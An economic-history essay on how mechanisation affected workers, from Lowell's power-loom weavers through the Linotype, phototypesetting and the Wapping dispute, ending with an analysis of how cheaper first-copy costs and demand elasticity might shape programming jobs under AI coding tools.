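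Some historians have seen the change as simple exploitation, in which the mill made the women work harder. Bessen reasoned that if extra effort were the only cause, weavers should have produced most in the early summer of 1842, when they had the third loom and the piece rate had not yet been cut. Output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844, which supports learning as the main cause, though Bessen accepts that the women may well have worked harder too. Over the twenty years, output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year, and he credits new inventions with at most 0.3 percentage points of this. In the published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen's explanation is that better weavers spent less time watching their looms.

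The mills had a reason not to do this earlier. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) shows that Lowell's first weavers were mostly literate farm girls who stayed only temporarily. After 1842 the mills increasingly hired local women, many of them Irish and some illiterate. These women learned more slowly but stayed longer, so the mills had more time to profit from what they had learned.

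The weavers got little of the gain at first. Between 1835 and 1855 their hourly pay rose only 9.6%, while the cloth each made in an hour rose by about 80%. By early 1843 the mill had cut the piece rate by 28%, so a woman who ran three looms as well as she had run two made 50% more cloth but earned about 8% more. According to *Does the historical record suggest that today’s wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015), a blog post about Bessen's research, weavers' pay barely moved between 1830 and 1860 and then more than doubled by 1900.

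Part of that later increase must have come from the general rise in American wages, since unskilled workers' pay also more than doubled over the century. But Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, finds that each round of automation removed some of the weaver's tasks and made skill at the remaining ones more valuable, which counts against the idea that the power loom made weaving unskilled work. Lancashire may have been different, since English weavers tended fewer looms than Americans after 1842. In both countries the new skill did little to help male handloom weavers, because the mills mostly taught it to women.

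*Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) compares Japanese silk-weaving factories that adopted the power loom in the early twentieth century with nearby factories that did not. The adopters kept their women weavers, hired more male mechanics, and raised wages modestly despite large gains in output per worker. But many low-wage factories closed, and the industry as a whole lost a substantial number of jobs, which a study of only the adopters would have missed.

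## Why did the Linotype not destroy the printers' trade?

American newspapers began to replace hand typesetting on a large scale in about 1890, some fifty years after most handloom weavers had lost their work. One person at a Linotype could set as much type as four people working by hand, and many compositors expected to lose their work as the weavers had. Some did, but by 1904 the trade employed more skilled printers than before the machine, and most machine operators worked shorter hours for better hourly pay.

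### How the machine worked

Inventors had been trying to replace the compositor since the 1820s. Kjaer (1929), in *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, counts more than a hundred typesetting machines before 1885. Most handled ordinary metal type. The operator pressed a key, and a letter slid out of its tube and joined one long row. A second person divided the row into lines and spaced the words by hand so that each line filled the column. After printing, someone had to return every letter to the right tube.

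Printers measured output in ems. An em is a square as high as the type, with room for about two letters. The Thorne, one of the better machines, set about 9,000 ems an hour with two operators, but only 3,000 to 4,000 with one. The Paige compositor set, spaced and sorted the type automatically, but it had about 18,000 parts and proved too complicated to succeed.

History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* quotes Ellic Howe, a historian of the London compositors, on why these machines rarely paid in London. They were three times as fast as a fast hand compositor, but they saved money only if boys or women sorted the used type for low wages, which the London compositors' union would not accept. Some provincial newspapers, where the unions were weaker, did use the machines between 1870 and 1900.

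Ottmar Mergenthaler, a German-born engineer in Baltimore who had trained as a clockmaker, removed the sorting problem by storing moulds instead of type. Each mould, or matrix, was a small piece of brass with the shape of a letter sunk into its edge. When the operator pressed a key, a matrix dropped from a magazine at the top of the machine into a row, with wedge-shaped spacers between the words. At the end of the line the operator pressed a lever, and the machine used the wedges to spread the words to the full width of the column, moved the row up to a casting mould, and pumped in molten metal. The metal set into a solid bar, called a slug, with the whole line of text raised along one edge.

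The machine then carried the matrices back to the top, where each dropped into its own channel. As the Library of Congress' *The Linotype* explains, every letter's matrix had a different set of notches, which determined where it dropped. Meanwhile the operator typed the next line. After printing, workers melted the slugs down, so nobody had to put type away, a job that had taken about a fifth of the compositors' time.

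The *New York Tribune*, whose publisher had invested in the Linotype, first used the machine in July 1886. The early gains were modest. In a week of May 1889, 31 compositors using Linotypes at the *Tribune* set twice as much as the same number had set by hand in 1885, according to the Alexander Lawson Archive's *December 13*. The improved 1890 model was the first to succeed commercially.

### The threat and the actual loss

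The best study of what happened next is the first chapter of Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), first published as an article in 1904. It starts by estimating how many hand compositors the Linotype could displace.

By the end of 1903 the factories had made 8,618 Linotypes for the American and Canadian market and for export. Barnett subtracted the machines that had been exported or destroyed and estimated that about 7,500 were in use in the two countries. An operator set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour and a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000, so Barnett counted each machine as equal to four men, which gives 30,000 hand compositors. But many offices ran their machines for two or three shifts, and the union counted about three operators for every two machines, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators also worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked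 ten. Subtracting a fifth for the shorter day gives a total equal to 36,000 hand compositors.

The estimate counts hand compositors' jobs but leaves out the new keyboard jobs, of which there were about 11,000, at three operators to every two machines. If customers had wanted no more type than before, the trade would therefore have lost about 25,000 jobs. But 1,000 ems an hour looks generous for hand work. Kjaer puts the average at about 750, which would make one machine equal to five men or more. The estimate gives a fair idea of the size of the threat, but the exact number is unreliable.

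Barnett also cited a count that the secretary of the New York printers' union made in 1895, covering fifteen offices with 293 Linotypes. These offices employed 1,512 printers before the machines arrived and 968 afterwards. The loss was 544 jobs, or 36%, which is fewer than two per machine. The count may miss part of the loss, because it lists 396 substitutes who had filled in for absent men, without giving the number who still had work. But business was poor in those years, so some of the jobs might have gone anyway.

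Part of the gap between four and two arose because the offices put their own compositors on the machines, so 300 to 400 of the men who had lost their hand work stayed on the payroll. These men were still learning, and averaged only 3,445 ems an hour. Publishers also wanted more type set. They stopped filling columns with ready-made plates bought from outside, and installed enough machines to handle the rush in the last hours before the paper went to press.

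Publishers who only wanted to cut costs could cut many more jobs. During the depression of the 1890s, *The Age* went from 120 compositors to 44 and the *Argus* kept only 20, according to Melbourne's Old Treasury Building museum.

### Thicker newspapers

Barnett dates the recovery to 1897, after which extra demand for typesetting more than offset the labour the machines saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900, newspapers that had bought Linotypes in about 1895 employed as many printers as before. This was an opinion, not a count, though the president of the printers' union gave evidence on the point to a federal commission.

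The printers were lucky that demand grew in a way that required more typesetting. Type is set once, however many copies are printed, so if publishers had lowered their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the pressmen would have had more work but the compositors would not. Instead, publishers competed by adding pages, and compositors had to set the type for each one. Kjaer describes a typical newspaper whose daily issue averaged 12 pages in 1896, 24 in 1916 and 36 in 1926. In book and commercial printing, competition lowered prices and customers ordered far more. A trade journal complained in 1896 that printing firms were foolishly giving away gains they should have kept, and guessed that fewer than one in ten was making more profit than when it set type by hand.

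It is hard to say how much of this growth the Linotype caused. Rotary presses and cheap paper also made thick newspapers possible, and Kjaer thinks the main reason for them was that American business had come to depend on the daily press. The economy was also recovering in the late 1890s. Still, a newspaper has only a few hours to set each issue, and no composing room could have filled 36 pages by hand in that time. Cheaper typesetting was probably necessary for the growth but not its only cause.

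The longest run of employment figures comes from the US census, as reported by Kjaer. The figures cover newspapers and magazines together, and the production workers counted include pressmen and others as well as compositors.

| Year | Production workers | All workers | Copies of one issue of every title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 85,975 | 106,095 | 68 million |
| 1914 | 114,375 | 212,000 | 206 million |
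| 1919 | 120,381 | 228,630 | 222 million |
| 1923 | 115,646 | 238,548 | 232 million |
| 1925 | 117,001 | 247,758 | 260 million |

Production jobs rose by 36% between 1889, when hardly anyone had a Linotype, and 1925. Production workers were not displaced on the scale of the hand spinners or the handloom weavers. But the American population grew by about 83% over the same period, so the number of production workers per person fell by roughly a quarter. Almost all the increase in production jobs came before 1914, and the figures leave out the bad years of the 1890s. They also omit the smallest firms in 1923 and 1925, which makes the later numbers slightly too low. Most of the industry's job growth was outside the composing room and the pressroom, among staff such as editors and office workers, whose numbers rose from about 20,000 to about 131,000.

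### Who lost, and what the others gained

The worst years for printers were 1894 to 1896, when publishers were installing machines fastest and business was depressed. The printers' main union kept no record of unemployment, but a small union of German-speaking printers did. A fifth of its 1,300 members were out of work in October 1893, though probably more because of the depression than the machine.

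The printers who never got their jobs back were mostly older. They could not work the keyboard fast enough, and many had spent their lives setting plain text, the work the Linotype did best. They had little experience of advertisements, headlines or page make-up, where employers still needed printers. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left the trade. A few formed partnerships and sold typesetting to publishers below the union's rate, or started little newspapers.

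The recovery did little for these men, who lost the use of their skill even as total employment rose. According to Barnett, the younger printers in other branches moved to the machines, and newcomers to the trade filled most of the places they left.

Unions in several cities tried to spread the work by limiting members to five days a week so that substitutes could have the remaining shifts. This helped some men through the slump, but it could not bring back jobs for people who set only plain text.

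The operators' biggest gain was a shorter day. Hand compositors on newspapers had usually worked at least ten hours a day, including the time they spent putting type away. The union asked for eight hours on the machines, and publishers hardly resisted, because they needed a great deal of typesetting capacity just before press time. Of 1,536 union agreements in force at the start of 1904, 68% set the operators' week at 48 hours or less. Because large cities tended to have the shorter hours, Barnett estimates that 80 to 90% of union operators had a week of 48 hours or less. Proofreaders and other printers in the same rooms got the shorter day too.

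He also compared the 1891 rates for hand work in the ten largest cities with the 1904 rates for operators. Assuming that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour, he estimated that hourly pay rose by about 20%, although the city rates he lists give a rise nearer 25%. Because the working day was shorter, a day's pay at the union minimum was about the same as before. But many operators earned more than the minimum, and if hand compositors had really averaged 750 ems an hour, the rise in hourly pay was considerably larger.

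Work became steadier as well. Plain text is the easiest part of composition to learn, so employers had hired far more apprentices than the trade needed and paid them little to set it. This created a surplus of printers, and some of them, known as tramp printers, went from town to town looking for a few days' work. Once machines set the plain text, apprentices were less profitable and employers hired fewer of them. By 1904 tramp printers had almost disappeared from the larger towns.

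In return the operators did more tiring work. They had to read, spell, divide words and judge spacing as a hand compositor did, but several times as fast. The union passed rules against employers' daily quotas and even speed contests, with little effect. In New York the minimum output for a competent operator was 18,000 ems in an eight-hour day in 1894, or 2,250 an hour. By 1926 it was 4,500 an hour, according to Kjaer, though part of the increase came from better machines and longer practice. Operators also sat beside a pot of molten metal. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics study of printers' health listed possible lead fumes among the hazards, along with the lead dust that hand compositors already faced.

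### Why printers got the keyboards

The International Typographical Union, which covered the United States and Canada, decided early not to fight the machine. In 1888, when fewer than a hundred were running in the two countries, it recommended that its local branches recognise typesetting machines and try to get union members to operate them at the same pay as hand compositors. The next year it ruled that only trained printers could run them in offices under its control. Some printers were reluctant to use the machines at first, and in 1890 the union had to urge its members to learn.

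A newly trained operator was slow for several weeks, so employers had little reason to pay him a full wage. The union's branches therefore agreed to temporary lower rates called "learners' scales". Several large branches bought or rented Linotypes for members to practise on. The union kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, when it let them work at the keyboard for the last three months of their training. The young learned faster than the displaced men, who had to master the machine or leave.

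The union's national leaders strongly advised against lowering the price of hand work to compete with the Linotype. Its president, William Prescott, calculated that compositors would have to accept cuts of 40 to 60%, and at that price almost any unskilled job would pay better.

Many people at the time credited the outcome to the union's strength, including Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, who did so before the federal commission. The labour economist John Commons argued in 1906 that the Linotype could have replaced boys apprenticed for three years with girls trained for three months, and that only the union had prevented it. Barnett, however, thought the union succeeded because printers were the most profitable operators, and that its policy mainly gave them the chance to prove it.

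His argument depends on the cost of the machine. Suppose that a Linotype costs its owner $4 a day, a printer earns $4 and an untrained operator $2. The machine costs $8 a day with the printer and $6 with the novice, so the printer is the better bargain if he sets over a third more type. If the machine cost nothing, he would have to set over twice as much. An expensive machine whose output depends on the operator therefore favours skilled labour. Output on the Linotype did vary with the operator. The Skyscraper Museum cites an 1891 magazine article in which a first-time user set over 1,100 ems in an hour, faster than most hand compositors, but the New York operators of 1895 were setting three times as much.

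Barnett also reported that publishers in several cities had tried untrained operators and given up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, nearly always chose printers, and so did offices in other countries. The proportion of operators who belonged to the union rose between 1901 and 1904, but it should have fallen if the union's rule had gone against employers' interests.

Events in Toronto fit this account less well. *Defending "The Art Preservative"* (Burr, 1993) describes publishers there who regarded the Linotype as a kind of typewriter and wanted women to run it for lower wages. In October 1892 the Toronto *News* refused the union's pay scale, locked out its compositors and brought in non-union operators, several of them women. Two other firms in the city replaced their men with cheaper labour that winter. In 1895 a fourth put women on its machine at less than the union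 rate, telling the union that it needed cheap labour to keep up with a competitor. The union won back three of the four offices through disputes and settlements. Under the agreement at the *News*, union men learned the machine on reduced pay for six weeks, and anyone who reached 2,000 ems an hour then took over from a non-union operator. These employers changed because the union forced them to, not because they had concluded that women were unprofitable.

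In a 1901 union count that Burr reproduces, women were about 15% of the non-union operators (99 out of 656) but only 2.5% of the union ones. Women made up roughly 15% of all American printers and compositors at the time, so the union probably did keep them away from the keyboards. It also caused part of the men's advantage in skill, since women in the trade seldom got a full apprenticeship. Yet 85% of the non-union operators were men, which supports Barnett's view that most employers would have chosen printers anyway. The two accounts are compatible if skill made printers worth their wages and the union decided who had the chance to acquire it.

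For a wider test, Barnett compared the Linotype with machines in two other American trades that had strong unions.

| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Use of the old skill at the machine | Demand for the product | Effect on the hand workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Grew strongly, partly because of the machine | Few lost their trade for good |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some | Grew for other reasons | Few lost their trade |
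| Stone-planer, which cut flat surfaces and mouldings | Up to 8 | Some | Did not grow | About half lost their trade |
| Automatic bottle machines | Up to 18 | Little or none | Grew for other reasons | Most lost their trade |

The stonecutters resisted planing machines, and in Chicago their local union, which did not belong to the national one, stopped the machines altogether from June 1899 until after a strike in 1900. Employers moved work to the quarries or to non-union men, and the stonecutters' unions lost the chance to put their own members on the machines. On its own, this comparison suggests that the printers' willingness to accept the Linotype saved their trade.

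The glass-bottle blowers are the better test, because their union also accepted machinery, and the semi-automatic machines did it little damage. The speed of the automatic machines did not depend on who tended them, so employers had no use for a blower's skill. The number of blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 by 1924, although Americans were buying far more bottles. Barnett concluded that a union could do much for the wages of members who kept their jobs, but could change the number displaced only within narrow limits. A handful of cases cannot prove this, and none of them shows what would have happened to printers without a union, but they make it seem unlikely that the printers' policy would have worked if the machine had not needed printers.

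## How did offset printing and phototypesetting end the compositor's trade?

The Linotype still produced metal type, which newspapers needed compositors to assemble into pages. The United States had about 184,000 compositors and typesetters in 1930 and 183,000 in 1960, according to the Census Bureau. By 1990 it had about 72,000. In those thirty years offset presses removed the need for metal type. Photographic and then computer typesetting passed the compositor's tasks to typists, reporters and designers.

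### Printing from a flat plate

In letterpress, the method printers had used since Gutenberg, raised letters pick up ink from a roller and press it onto the paper, so someone had to make every line in metal. Large newspapers needed a further step because flat pages of type did not fit a fast rotary press. Workers called stereotypers pressed a sheet of damp papier-mâché onto the finished page to make a mould, then cast a curved metal plate from it.

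An offset plate has no raised letters and works because grease and water do not mix. The platemaker lays a film negative of the page over a thin metal sheet with a light-sensitive coating and shines a strong light through it. The light hardens the coating where the letters are, and the rest washes off. On the press, one set of rollers dampens the plate, and the bare metal holds the water. Another set applies greasy ink, which sticks only to the hardened image. The plate prints onto a rubber-covered cylinder, which prints onto the paper. The rubber gives way to small bumps, so the image is clean even on rough paper. Ira Rubel, a New Jersey printer, built an offset press in about 1904 after noticing that when a sheet failed to feed, the press printed on its own rubber backing, which then left an unusually sharp image on the back of the next sheet.

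Offset printing alone did not put compositors out of work, because for decades many offset printers still set their text in metal, printed one good copy and photographed it. But a printing plate could be made from a photograph of anything, including a typewritten page. When printers at Chicago's newspapers struck in November 1947, office staff typed the news on special typewriters that evened out the line lengths, and the papers photographed the typed pages and etched plates from the photographs. The results looked uneven, but the papers came out for nearly two years without compositors.

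### From metal to film to screen

A phototypesetter replaced the Linotype's brass moulds with a negative of the alphabet, often on a spinning disc. As the right letter passed, a lamp flashed through it and a lens projected its image onto photographic paper. Two French engineers, René Higonnet and Louis Moyroud, developed one of the first successful models in the 1940s. The paper came out in long strips, which a compositor cut up with a knife, waxed on the back and stuck down on a board in the shape of the page, a job called paste-up. A camera then photographed the board to make the negative for the printing plate.

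The keyboard no longer had to be part of the typesetting machine. Even before phototypesetting, some newspapers had typists punch the text into paper tape that ran a Linotype automatically, and news agencies sent the same tape to many papers at once. In the early 1960s newspapers began to use computers to decide where each line should end, which had been one of the operator's main skills. The Linotype's 90-key layout took printers years to master, but the new keyboards were like those of ordinary typewriters, which millions of office workers could already use.

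Barnett had argued that publishers paid for printers to run the Linotype because its output depended on the operator. That reason disappeared in the 1970s, when a phototypesetter could set hundreds of lines a minute from stored text, no matter who had typed it.

During the 1970s newspapers gave their reporters computer terminals. Until then an operator had retyped every story a reporter wrote. Now the reporter's text went to the editor's screen and then to the typesetting machine without being retyped. Programs later let editors make up pages on a screen as well, by positioning the stories and headlines.

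Desktop publishing brought the same methods to small offices after 1985, when Apple's Macintosh, a laser printer and Aldus's PageMaker layout program could do much of what a typesetting firm did. PostScript, Adobe's language for describing a page, linked them. As Typotheque's *New Faces* explains, any device that could interpret PostScript could print the page, so customers no longer depended on a single manufacturer's fonts and machines.

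| Task | About 1950 | 1970s | About 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the text for print | Linotype operator, from the reporter's copy | Typist, and increasingly the reporter | Reporter or author |
| Dividing it into lines | Linotype operator | Computer | Computer |
| Making up the page | Compositor, in metal | Compositor, with knife and wax | Designer or editor, on screen |
| Making the printing surface | Stereotyper | Platemaker | Platemaker |

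### The fall in numbers

The trade still looked like a reasonable career in the early 1950s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1953) included a chapter on hand compositors and typesetters in a guide to printing jobs, part of a careers advice programme that the Veterans Administration helped fund.

| Year | Compositors and typesetters | Pressmen and plate printers |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 184,000 | 31,000 |
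| 1940 | 181,000 | 36,000 |
| 1950 | 182,000 | 51,000 |
| 1960 | 183,000 | 75,000 |
| 1960, on the 1970 definitions | 193,000 | 85,000 |
| 1970 | 163,000 | 160,000 |
| 1990 | 72,000 | not comparable |

The number of compositors held steady before 1960, but their share of the workforce fell slowly, from 38 in every 10,000 workers to 27. Their number then fell by about 16% in the 1960s, on comparable definitions, while the number of pressmen almost doubled. Printers were producing far more than before, so a lack of demand for print cannot explain the compositors' decline.

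The 2000 census no longer counted typesetters separately. It grouped them with platemakers and others as "prepress technicians", who prepare jobs for the press. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series shows 57,000 full-time employees in this wider group in 2000 and 33,000 in 2006. Those figures leave out part-timers and the self-employed, but clearly few compositors were left.

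The International Typographical Union shrank along with the trade. The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) puts its membership at around 120,000 at its peak in the late 1960s and about 45,000 in 1986. That November, members voted by more than four to one to join the Communications Workers of America, a union mostly of telephone workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The typographers had spent ten years looking for a larger union to join. CWA's *Printing, Publishing and Media Workers* dates the merger to 1987. The successor section, PPMWS, at one point reported a little over 8,000 members, some of them in other occupations.

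### New York, 1962 to 1963

On 8 December 1962 the New York branch of the union, led by its president, Bertram Powers, struck four of the city's daily newspapers. The other main publishers shut their papers in support of the four, and most New Yorkers had no local daily for 114 days. The printers wanted more money, a shorter week and control over the punched tape that could run a Linotype without a printer at the keys.

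The settlement raised the printers' pay and benefits by $12.63 a week over two years and cut their working week from 36¼ hours to 35. It set narrow limits on the use of tape from outside. The printers also won a contract that ended on the same date as those of other newspaper unions, so publishers could no longer settle with the weakest union first. When the publishers won more freedom to use tape in the mid-1960s, they had to pay the savings into a fund for the printers it would displace.

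These terms protected the printers' jobs at the papers that survived. The *Daily Mirror* closed in October 1963. Three others merged in 1966, and the merged paper closed the next year. The strike contributed by costing them money they could not spare, but all of them had also been losing readers or advertisers to television and the suburbs. The printers there lost their jobs with everyone else, despite their control over tape.

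### New York, 1974

By the early 1970s publishers elsewhere were setting type much more cheaply than the New York papers could. In 1974 Powers agreed to an eleven-year contract that let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate their composing rooms as they liked. In return, the papers guaranteed work until retirement to about 1,800 printers, including regular substitutes, and offered incentives to retire early. The *Times* set its last pages in metal in July 1978, and printers who had run Linotypes moved to the new keyboards and to paste-up.

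The *Washington Post* made a similar promise in an agreement the same year. According to the American Postal Worker, the *Post* employed about 1,000 printers in 1974. It offered them a buyout when it signed the contract and another every two or three years after that. About 500 printers remained in October 1980, when the last Linotype page went to press, and all of them had retrained to cut and paste strips of film. The last printers accepted severance packages soon after a later agreement ran out in late 2000.

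The guarantee was about as good as anyone on the list could have hoped for, and handloom weavers had nothing like it. But it covered only existing workers, and the publishers did not need to replace those who left, so the trade had no future entrants. The existing workers were also a narrow group. *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), by Bolshevik Tendency, a Trotskyist group with its own quarrel with craft unions, describes apprenticeships that passed from father to son and a membership with hardly any black printers. Women gained little from the guarantees either. In the 1970s many small firms bought phototypesetters and hired women to run them at a fraction of the union wage. The union, confident in its existing contracts, decided not to organise these shops.

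### Wapping, 1986

British compositors kept control of typesetting for longer. Their union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that its members type all the text for Fleet Street's national papers, even if a journalist had already typed it into a computer. *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* closed for almost a year in 1978 and 1979 in a dispute over this and other issues, and when they reopened, union members still did the typesetting.

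Rupert Murdoch's News International owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World*, and bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. It secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London and recruited staff with the help of the electricians' union. It then asked the print unions to accept a legally binding contract that banned strikes, ended the closed shop (a rule that only union members could be hired) and let managers assign work freely. The unions refused and went on strike on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed about 5,500 people and produced all four papers at Wapping that weekend. Most of the journalists went there after the company offered them higher pay and private health insurance, and they typed their own stories into the system.

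Pickets and police clashed outside the plant for more than a year. The courts fined the larger print union, SOGAT, and seized its funds. In February 1987 the unions gave up in exchange for payments to the dismissed workers. The settlement saved none of their jobs and gave their unions no place at Wapping. Many of the dismissed workers had been press assistants, packers, cleaners and clerks, whose work computer typesetting had not replaced. Computers let the company do without compositors, and it used the occasion to dismiss the other print workers too.

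The difference between the two cities probably had more to do with timing and law than with the technology. In 1974 the New York publishers could not easily publish if the printers walked out, and they remembered the 114-day strike. Murdoch had a working plant before the strike began, and recent laws had restricted the right of British unions to picket other workplaces.

### What happened to skill

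The economist Andrew Zimbalist described in a 1979 essay on printing how tape, photography and computers had split the compositor's job into typing and pasting, which employers could give to people with less training. In a 1982 article on the American industry from 1931 to 1978, the sociologists Michael Wallace and Arne Kalleberg concluded that craft skill had declined, mainly because of employers' investment in expensive equipment. *American Graphic Design in the 1990s* (2019) similarly lists deskilling, faster work and the loss of control over the shop floor among the printers' experiences.

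Cynthia Cockburn's *Brothers* (1983), a study of London compositors, complicates the claim that new technology deskilled them. The men she interviewed thought of the typewriter keyboard as something for women, and some found paste-up embarrassing after working with metal. But fast, accurate typing is also a skill. It was poorly paid partly because women did it, and the compositors' unions had spent generations keeping women out of better-paid composition. When typists replace printers, a fall in pay therefore doesn't reflect only a fall in skill.

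Still, the new methods did deskill typesetting. Page design became more skilled, and the designers who took it over often had more formal education than compositors. Even the shrinking number of prepress jobs came to require formal education. *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, a US government careers guide, says that most of these workers now need training beyond secondary school in digital imaging software. A printer who had served a long apprenticeship in metal type had the wrong qualification for both design and prepress work.

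### Did the compositors become designers?

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, uses the compositor to explain what AI may do to software engineers. In this account, desktop publishing removed much of the manual production, but people still needed typography. Human work moved towards design, selection and judgement, so Schieferdecker sees the profession as having shifted rather than disappeared. Schieferdecker expects software engineers, similarly, to spend less time writing code and more time deciding what a system should do and checking that it does it.

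The amount of design work increased. *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, a trade article by Joe Webb for WhatTheyThink, counts 52,000 employees in American graphic design firms and about 4,000 freelancers in 1987. Some twenty years later there were 73,000 employees and 90,000 freelancers, almost three times as many people in all. Over the same period, employment in the specialist shops that set type and made plates fell from 70,000 to 25,000. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* shows the number of designers rising by 21% in the 1990s, to about 749,000, but that category also includes people who design interiors, clothes and flower arrangements.

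Webb finds it curious that printing lost about as many workers in ten years as publishing, design and advertising had gained in twenty. Those totals don't show that the same people changed jobs, partly because the dates do not fit very well. The typographical union had lost most of its members by 1986, only a year after desktop publishing arrived, and much of the growth in design came later. Schieferdecker dates the change from the arrival of desktop publishing, after most of the damage had been done.

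The *Post*'s printers moved from Linotype to paste-up, and most then took buyouts. A few stayed at the paper in jobs covered by the journalists' union, but nothing suggests that many became designers. Newspapers had too few design jobs to absorb them. The *2000 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* gives 10,630 graphic designers in the whole American newspaper industry, at a median wage of $13.55 an hour, whereas the *Post* alone had once employed about 1,000 printers. Some compositors, especially younger ones in small firms, must have learned the new programs, but no study cited here followed a group of them from one trade to the other, so their number is unknown.

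*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) claims that in every past change of this kind, workers already in the trade rarely retrained with success. Its example is telegraph operators, who numbered about 80,000 in 1920 and had almost vanished by 1960. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because many hand compositors learned the Linotype in the 1890s. Later printers also retrained successfully, but the paste-up work they learned lasted only until computers could make up pages. Desktop publishing is now shrinking too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* projects a 14% fall in jobs between 2025 and 2035, as designers and others do the layout themselves.

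Schieferdecker is right that typography survived, but probably wrong to say that the profession moved up. Most of the people in the profession left it, and others did the new work. The claim about software could still hold, because many programmers already choose the design as well as write the code, whereas compositors usually carried out page designs that editors and art directors had decided. The compositor is a much closer match for programmers who mainly turn other people's specifications into code.

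## When does cheaper production mean more jobs?

American printers produced more than ever after 1960, but most compositors lost their trade. The Linotype had earlier saved a great deal of labour too, but publishers then wanted so many extra pages that the trade grew. In both cases the number of jobs depended on whether demand grew faster than output per worker. Measuring this requires first deciding what counts as a unit of output, because some machines make copies cheaper to produce and others make the original cheaper.

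### The first copy and the rest

The cost of producing anything in quantity has two parts:

total cost = first-copy cost + per-copy cost × number of copies

A newspaper's first-copy cost is mainly composition, and its per-copy cost is mainly presswork and paper. Kjaer measured both in hours of labour, using 10,000 copies of a four-page paper as the standard job. In offices that still did everything by hand in 1896, the job took 385 hours in the composing room and 250 hours of printing and folding. Another 10,000 copies of the same pages took another 250 hours but no more composition. In one newspaper plant in 1926, the four pages took 145 hours of composing-room work and about 11 hours of stereotyping, and presswork took less than two hours for each 10,000 copies.

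| Copies of a four-page paper | Hours by hand, 1896 | Hours in one plant, 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 635 | 157.5 |
| 100,000 | 2,885 | 172.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,385 | 322.2 |

The hand-labour figures for the two larger runs assume the same rate of 250 hours per 10,000 copies. Nobody printed a million newspapers by hand in 1896, when the big papers had rotary presses that needed about three hours of labour per 10,000 copies.

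The presses cut the labour of printing by about 99%, while the Linotype and other improvements cut composing-room labour by about 62%. Composition therefore rose from 13% to 84% of the hours needed for a run of 100,000 copies. In 1896, typesetting four pages took 350 hours by hand and about 57 by machine, a sixth of the time. But people still had to read proofs, set many of the advertisements by hand and put the pages together, so thirty years later the composing room as a whole still needed more than a third of its old hours.

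The labour cost of the first 10,000 copies rose from $116 by hand in 1896 to an average of $229 by machine in 1926, because hourly wages had roughly tripled. Each further 10,000 cost less than $3 by machine, compared with $33 by hand, so a run of 50,000 was slightly cheaper by machine despite the higher wages.

The power loom and the rotary press made each additional yard of cloth or copy of a newspaper cheaper to produce. Cloth has hardly any first-copy cost beyond designing the pattern and setting up the warp, because every yard needs its own passes of the shuttle. The Linotype and AI coding tools make the first copy cheaper, which can make products for smaller markets worth producing. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and each customer will pay $100 for it. The program needs a thousand customers to cover its cost. If AI halves the cost of writing it, five hundred are enough, and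 somebody may now write programs for trades that were too small before.

Software is the extreme case, because for most programs nearly the whole cost of production is in the first copy. There are exceptions, such as programs that call an AI model each time someone uses them, which can cost the seller a good deal per customer.

That answers a common objection to Loy's talk of an industrial revolution in software, which is that software was already industrial. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the machine, produce a finished copy on demand, and the internet delivers it to millions of people. This is mass production of copies, but programmers still wrote the first copy by hand. Loy lists some of the help they had, including free reusable components and tools for building simple programs without code. Most of this help spared programmers from writing code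 that already existed, whereas AI agents also write the new code.

Programmers' jobs therefore depend on how much new code people want, including changes to old programs, and much less on how many people use each program. A program with ten times as many users needs only a little more code. Likewise, compositors got more work from extra pages but not from extra readers.

A lower first-copy cost may also change who writes the program. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) explains why most organisations have bought software instead of making it. A software company can spread development costs over many customers, while a firm that builds for its own use pays all of them. The firm must also check the program, move its data across, keep it running and bear the loss if it fails. AI agents clearly reduce the cost of writing the code, but it is uncertain how far they reduce these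 other costs.

### The demand rule

Suppose that a machine cuts the labour in each unit of a product to 1/k of what it was, and that competition makes the price fall in proportion. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand: at an elasticity of 2, for example, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, customers buy k^elasticity times as much as before. Each unit needs 1/k of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of

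k^elasticity ÷ k = k^(elasticity − 1)

If k = 2, the labour per unit and the price both halve. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much and employment falls to 0.71 times its old level. With an elasticity of exactly 1, sales double and employment stays the same.

Jobs increase if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1, whatever the speed of the machine. A faster machine makes the change larger in either direction. With k = 10, employment would roughly triple at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by about two-thirds at 0.5.

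The rule assumes that firms pass the saving on to customers. If firms kept all of it as profit, the price would not change, customers would not buy more, and a machine that halved the labour needed for each item would halve the jobs. American printing firms in the 1890s came close to meeting this assumption, since their trade press complained that they were giving their gains away.

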